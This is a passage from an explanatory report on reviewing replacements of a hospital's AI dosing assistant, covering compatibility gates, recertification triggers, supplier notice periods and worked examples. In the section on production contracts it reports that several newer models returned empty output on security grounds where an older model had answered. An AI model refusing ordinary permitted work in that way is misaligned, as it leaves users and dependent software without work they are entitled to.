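This seems sound for the data but less convincing for the frozen layers, because the retrained layers that receive their output may use it differently. Picardi and colleagues note that even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects on a model, and they say they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models trained in increments. Until one exists, the hospital could keep its hazard analysis, requirements and checks on old data if the change doesn't affect them, but it should repeat the tests of the model's behaviour.

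### Production contracts and gates

An operator that uses a hosted model may know little about how the supplier changed it, so it has to rely more on testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for such operators. The operator writes a "production contract", which lists rules for the model's output with a pass mark for each, and groups its tests by type of risk. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the pass marks and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

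Their example is an assistant that writes code. It must pass more than 95% of the database tests, produce valid formatting every time and never violate a security rule. If each group had 100 tests, a new model that passed all the database and formatting tests but only 90 of the security tests would average 96.7%. The gate would still block it because of the ten security violations.

Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, running 25 prompts by hand three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable across models. Output changed more on tasks that required JSON, a strict data format. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its results in extra information. Several newer models returned empty output on security grounds where an older model had filled it in. Any of these changes could break software that reads the output.

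The trial shows that the procedure can find real incompatibilities, but not how reliably it does so. Chishti and colleagues describe their pass marks as intuitive. They claim that overall scores would have hidden the faults, but they don't report those scores. Five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so a rule such as "no security violations" needs many more runs. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but identical prompts also passed in some runs and failed in others, so the difference may have been due to chance.

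A gate can block an update only if the operator controls when to adopt it. If the hospital uses a moving alias, the new model is already processing orders when the tests begin. The gate can then only raise an alarm and switch the hospital to a fallback.

### Numerical triggers for recertification

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sets criteria for when a system that identifies vehicles from surveillance aircraft needs recertification. The system needs it if its accuracy falls below a set level, if the distribution of its data or the model's architecture changes by more than 30%, if its operating conditions change in a major way, or if engineers change how it handles uncertain cases. The approach covers only software whose failure would have minor effects on the aircraft.

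A fixed threshold is easy to apply and hard to argue away under deadline pressure, but Sridhar and colleagues don't explain why they chose 30% or how to measure a 30% change in an architecture. In an earlier example, opening a children's ward raised children's share of the hospital's orders from 1% to 20%. This 19-percentage-point shift might not reach the threshold, but it made dangerous doses 20 times as common. Retraining with a new random seed wouldn't reach it either, because it changes neither the data nor the architecture.

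Their overall certification score has a similar weakness. The system scored 74.7 out of 100, which counts as "moderate assurance", although it scored only 52.5 for quality assurance. On the same scale, anything below 60 is "insufficient".

Hawkins shows a better way to set a number. In his example, one requirement is that a car's AI must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. Engineers start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then work out how many frames the car needs to confirm a sign and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably from its top speed. Hawkins doesn't publish the intermediate figures, but each one has a reason that someone can check.

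Engineers who know the reason can also tell when the number is out of date. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop within 80 metres from about 79 km/h, ignoring reaction time. From 100 km/h it would need about 129 metres, so anyone who raised the car's top speed would know the requirement had to change.

The hospital could derive a trigger for a new review from its model's error rate, which is one dangerous dose in every 500 children's orders. If the hospital will tolerate at most one such dose a day before the later checks, it can accept 500 children's orders a day, or 5% of all orders. A new review should therefore start when children's orders exceed that share. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, caution that a threshold estimated from tests is not a guarantee. This threshold also depends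 on the old model's error rate, so the hospital has to recalculate it for each new model.

### From authorisation to the new baseline

The clinical safety officer should see the failed tests and open questions as well as the average results. The officer can attach conditions to the authorisation, such as not using the new model for children's orders. The authorisation should also state what would stop the release, for example one fatal dosing error or a doubling of overrides. People find it harder to agree on a stopping rule once they have spent two months on an update.

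At each stage, the system owner has to check that the new version is fully in place. The 61508 Association's checklist includes a check that new software replaces earlier versions completely and correctly. If the hospital runs the assistant on ten servers and one keeps the old blocking threshold, a tenth of the orders may pass through an untested combination.

Any senior pharmacist on duty should be able to order a return to the old set without waiting for a meeting. After the last stage, the configuration manager records the new baseline. The monitors may also need updating because, as Picardi and colleagues note, a revised safety case can rest on new assumptions.

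### Temporary and emergency replacements

Temporary parts need the same review as permanent ones, because a part can fail on its first day. The temporary bypass at Flixborough failed after two months. A temporary approval should therefore have an expiry date, a named person who will remove the part, and a rule for what happens if the part is still in place after that date. Removing the part is another change that needs review, because staff may have adjusted other things to suit it.

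In an emergency, the hospital can shorten the review, but it should still identify the parts involved, ask what could go wrong and make sure it can switch back to the old component. The officer on call could approve the change, and a second person could review it the next working day.

Sometimes the safest emergency measure is to have the system do less. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reduced operating modes with explicit limits, and a return to normal only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the authorisation. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when the AI's safety is in doubt. This controller can be less capable than the AI as long as it keeps the system safe. The hospital's maximum-dose program could do part of this job while pharmacists check for allergies.

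### Supplier notice and withdrawn versions

How much notice the hospital needs depends on how long its review takes. A review would take about 12 weeks if the hospital needed two weeks to trace the claims and plan the tests, two weeks for pharmacists to mark answers, 30 days of parallel running and four weeks of staged release. If the new model fails and the hospital has to start again with another, it needs about six months' notice, which is what OpenAI gave API customers before shutting down GPT-5. ChatGPT subscribers got a month's notice for GPT-5.6, which is too short for one review.

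The contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes to the weights, runtime, filters, standing instructions and training rewards, and to keep the old and new versions available throughout the notice period. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, but the supplier should explain them soon afterwards. A single hospital may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, which is a reason to buy through a medical software company that can, or to choose a model the hospital can run itself.

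If the supplier withdraws the old version before the review ends, the hospital has to choose between a partly tested model and no model. It then has to show that the new model is safer than working without an assistant, which may be easier than showing that it is equivalent to the old one. But without an assistant, checking all 10,000 daily orders at two minutes each would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 pharmacists. Checking only the 1,000 riskiest would take four or five.

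A reasonable compromise is to use the new model only for the kinds of order it has already passed tests on, and send the riskiest of the rest to pharmacists. The officer should record this as a temporary approval, and the review should continue, so that the new model is not in effect approved just because the old one is being withdrawn.

### Three replacements at the hospital

Suppose the supplier offers the next version of its language model. New weights require a full review, so screening is quick. The safety engineer searches the safety case and finds three claims in doubt: that the advice is right on 95% of orders, that the classifier catches 95% of dangerous advice, and that pharmacists catch 80% of mistakes. The claim about the maximum-dose program still holds if the program can find the dose in the new model's text. A script can check this overnight on past orders.

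Pharmacists compare the two models on 12,400 orders, the number the hospital's margin requires, and read every dangerous negative flip. The test lead runs the classifier on the new model's mistakes and includes some patient records that contain the old model's advice. The two models then run in parallel for a month. The claim about pharmacists is the hardest to test beforehand, so the hospital shows them the new model's typical mistakes and then gives the new model 5% of orders. A second pharmacist rechecks a sample of those orders to see how many mistakes the first one caught.

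In the next case, the supplier changes the reward component to favour shorter advice. The review starts at the supplier, where experts read the highest-scoring answers before training begins. The supplier then notifies the hospital. The hospital's safety engineer asks what shorter advice might leave out and adds a claim that the assistant gives every necessary warning. The hospital still gives the retrained model a full review, but first tests it on 600 past orders that need a warning.

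Suppose the old model omits the warning on six of these orders and the new one on 30, although both are right on 95% of orders overall. The hospital rejects the new model, and the supplier reduces the reward for brevity and retrains it. The hospital can keep its impact analysis, but it should test the next candidate on fresh orders in case the supplier trained it on the ones the last model failed. If the hospital had already released the faulty model, it would have to restore the old one in the meantime.

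The last replacement, the urgent one, is a new safety classifier meant to catch overdoses of a newly approved drug that the old one misses. The officer on call approves running it beside the old one as a temporary change, so that either can block advice. The approval expires after 60 days. A one-day test checks whether the new classifier catches the known overdoses, how many extra false alarms pharmacists will have to handle, and whether the assistant still answers in time.

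The hospital does the full review before removing the old classifier. The test lead uses the hospital's own harmless advice to set a new threshold, then runs both classifiers on dangerous mistakes made by the current language model. Pharmacists read everything that only the old classifier blocked during the 60 days. If that includes nine pieces of dangerous advice, the hospital should keep both classifiers and record the pair as its new baseline.
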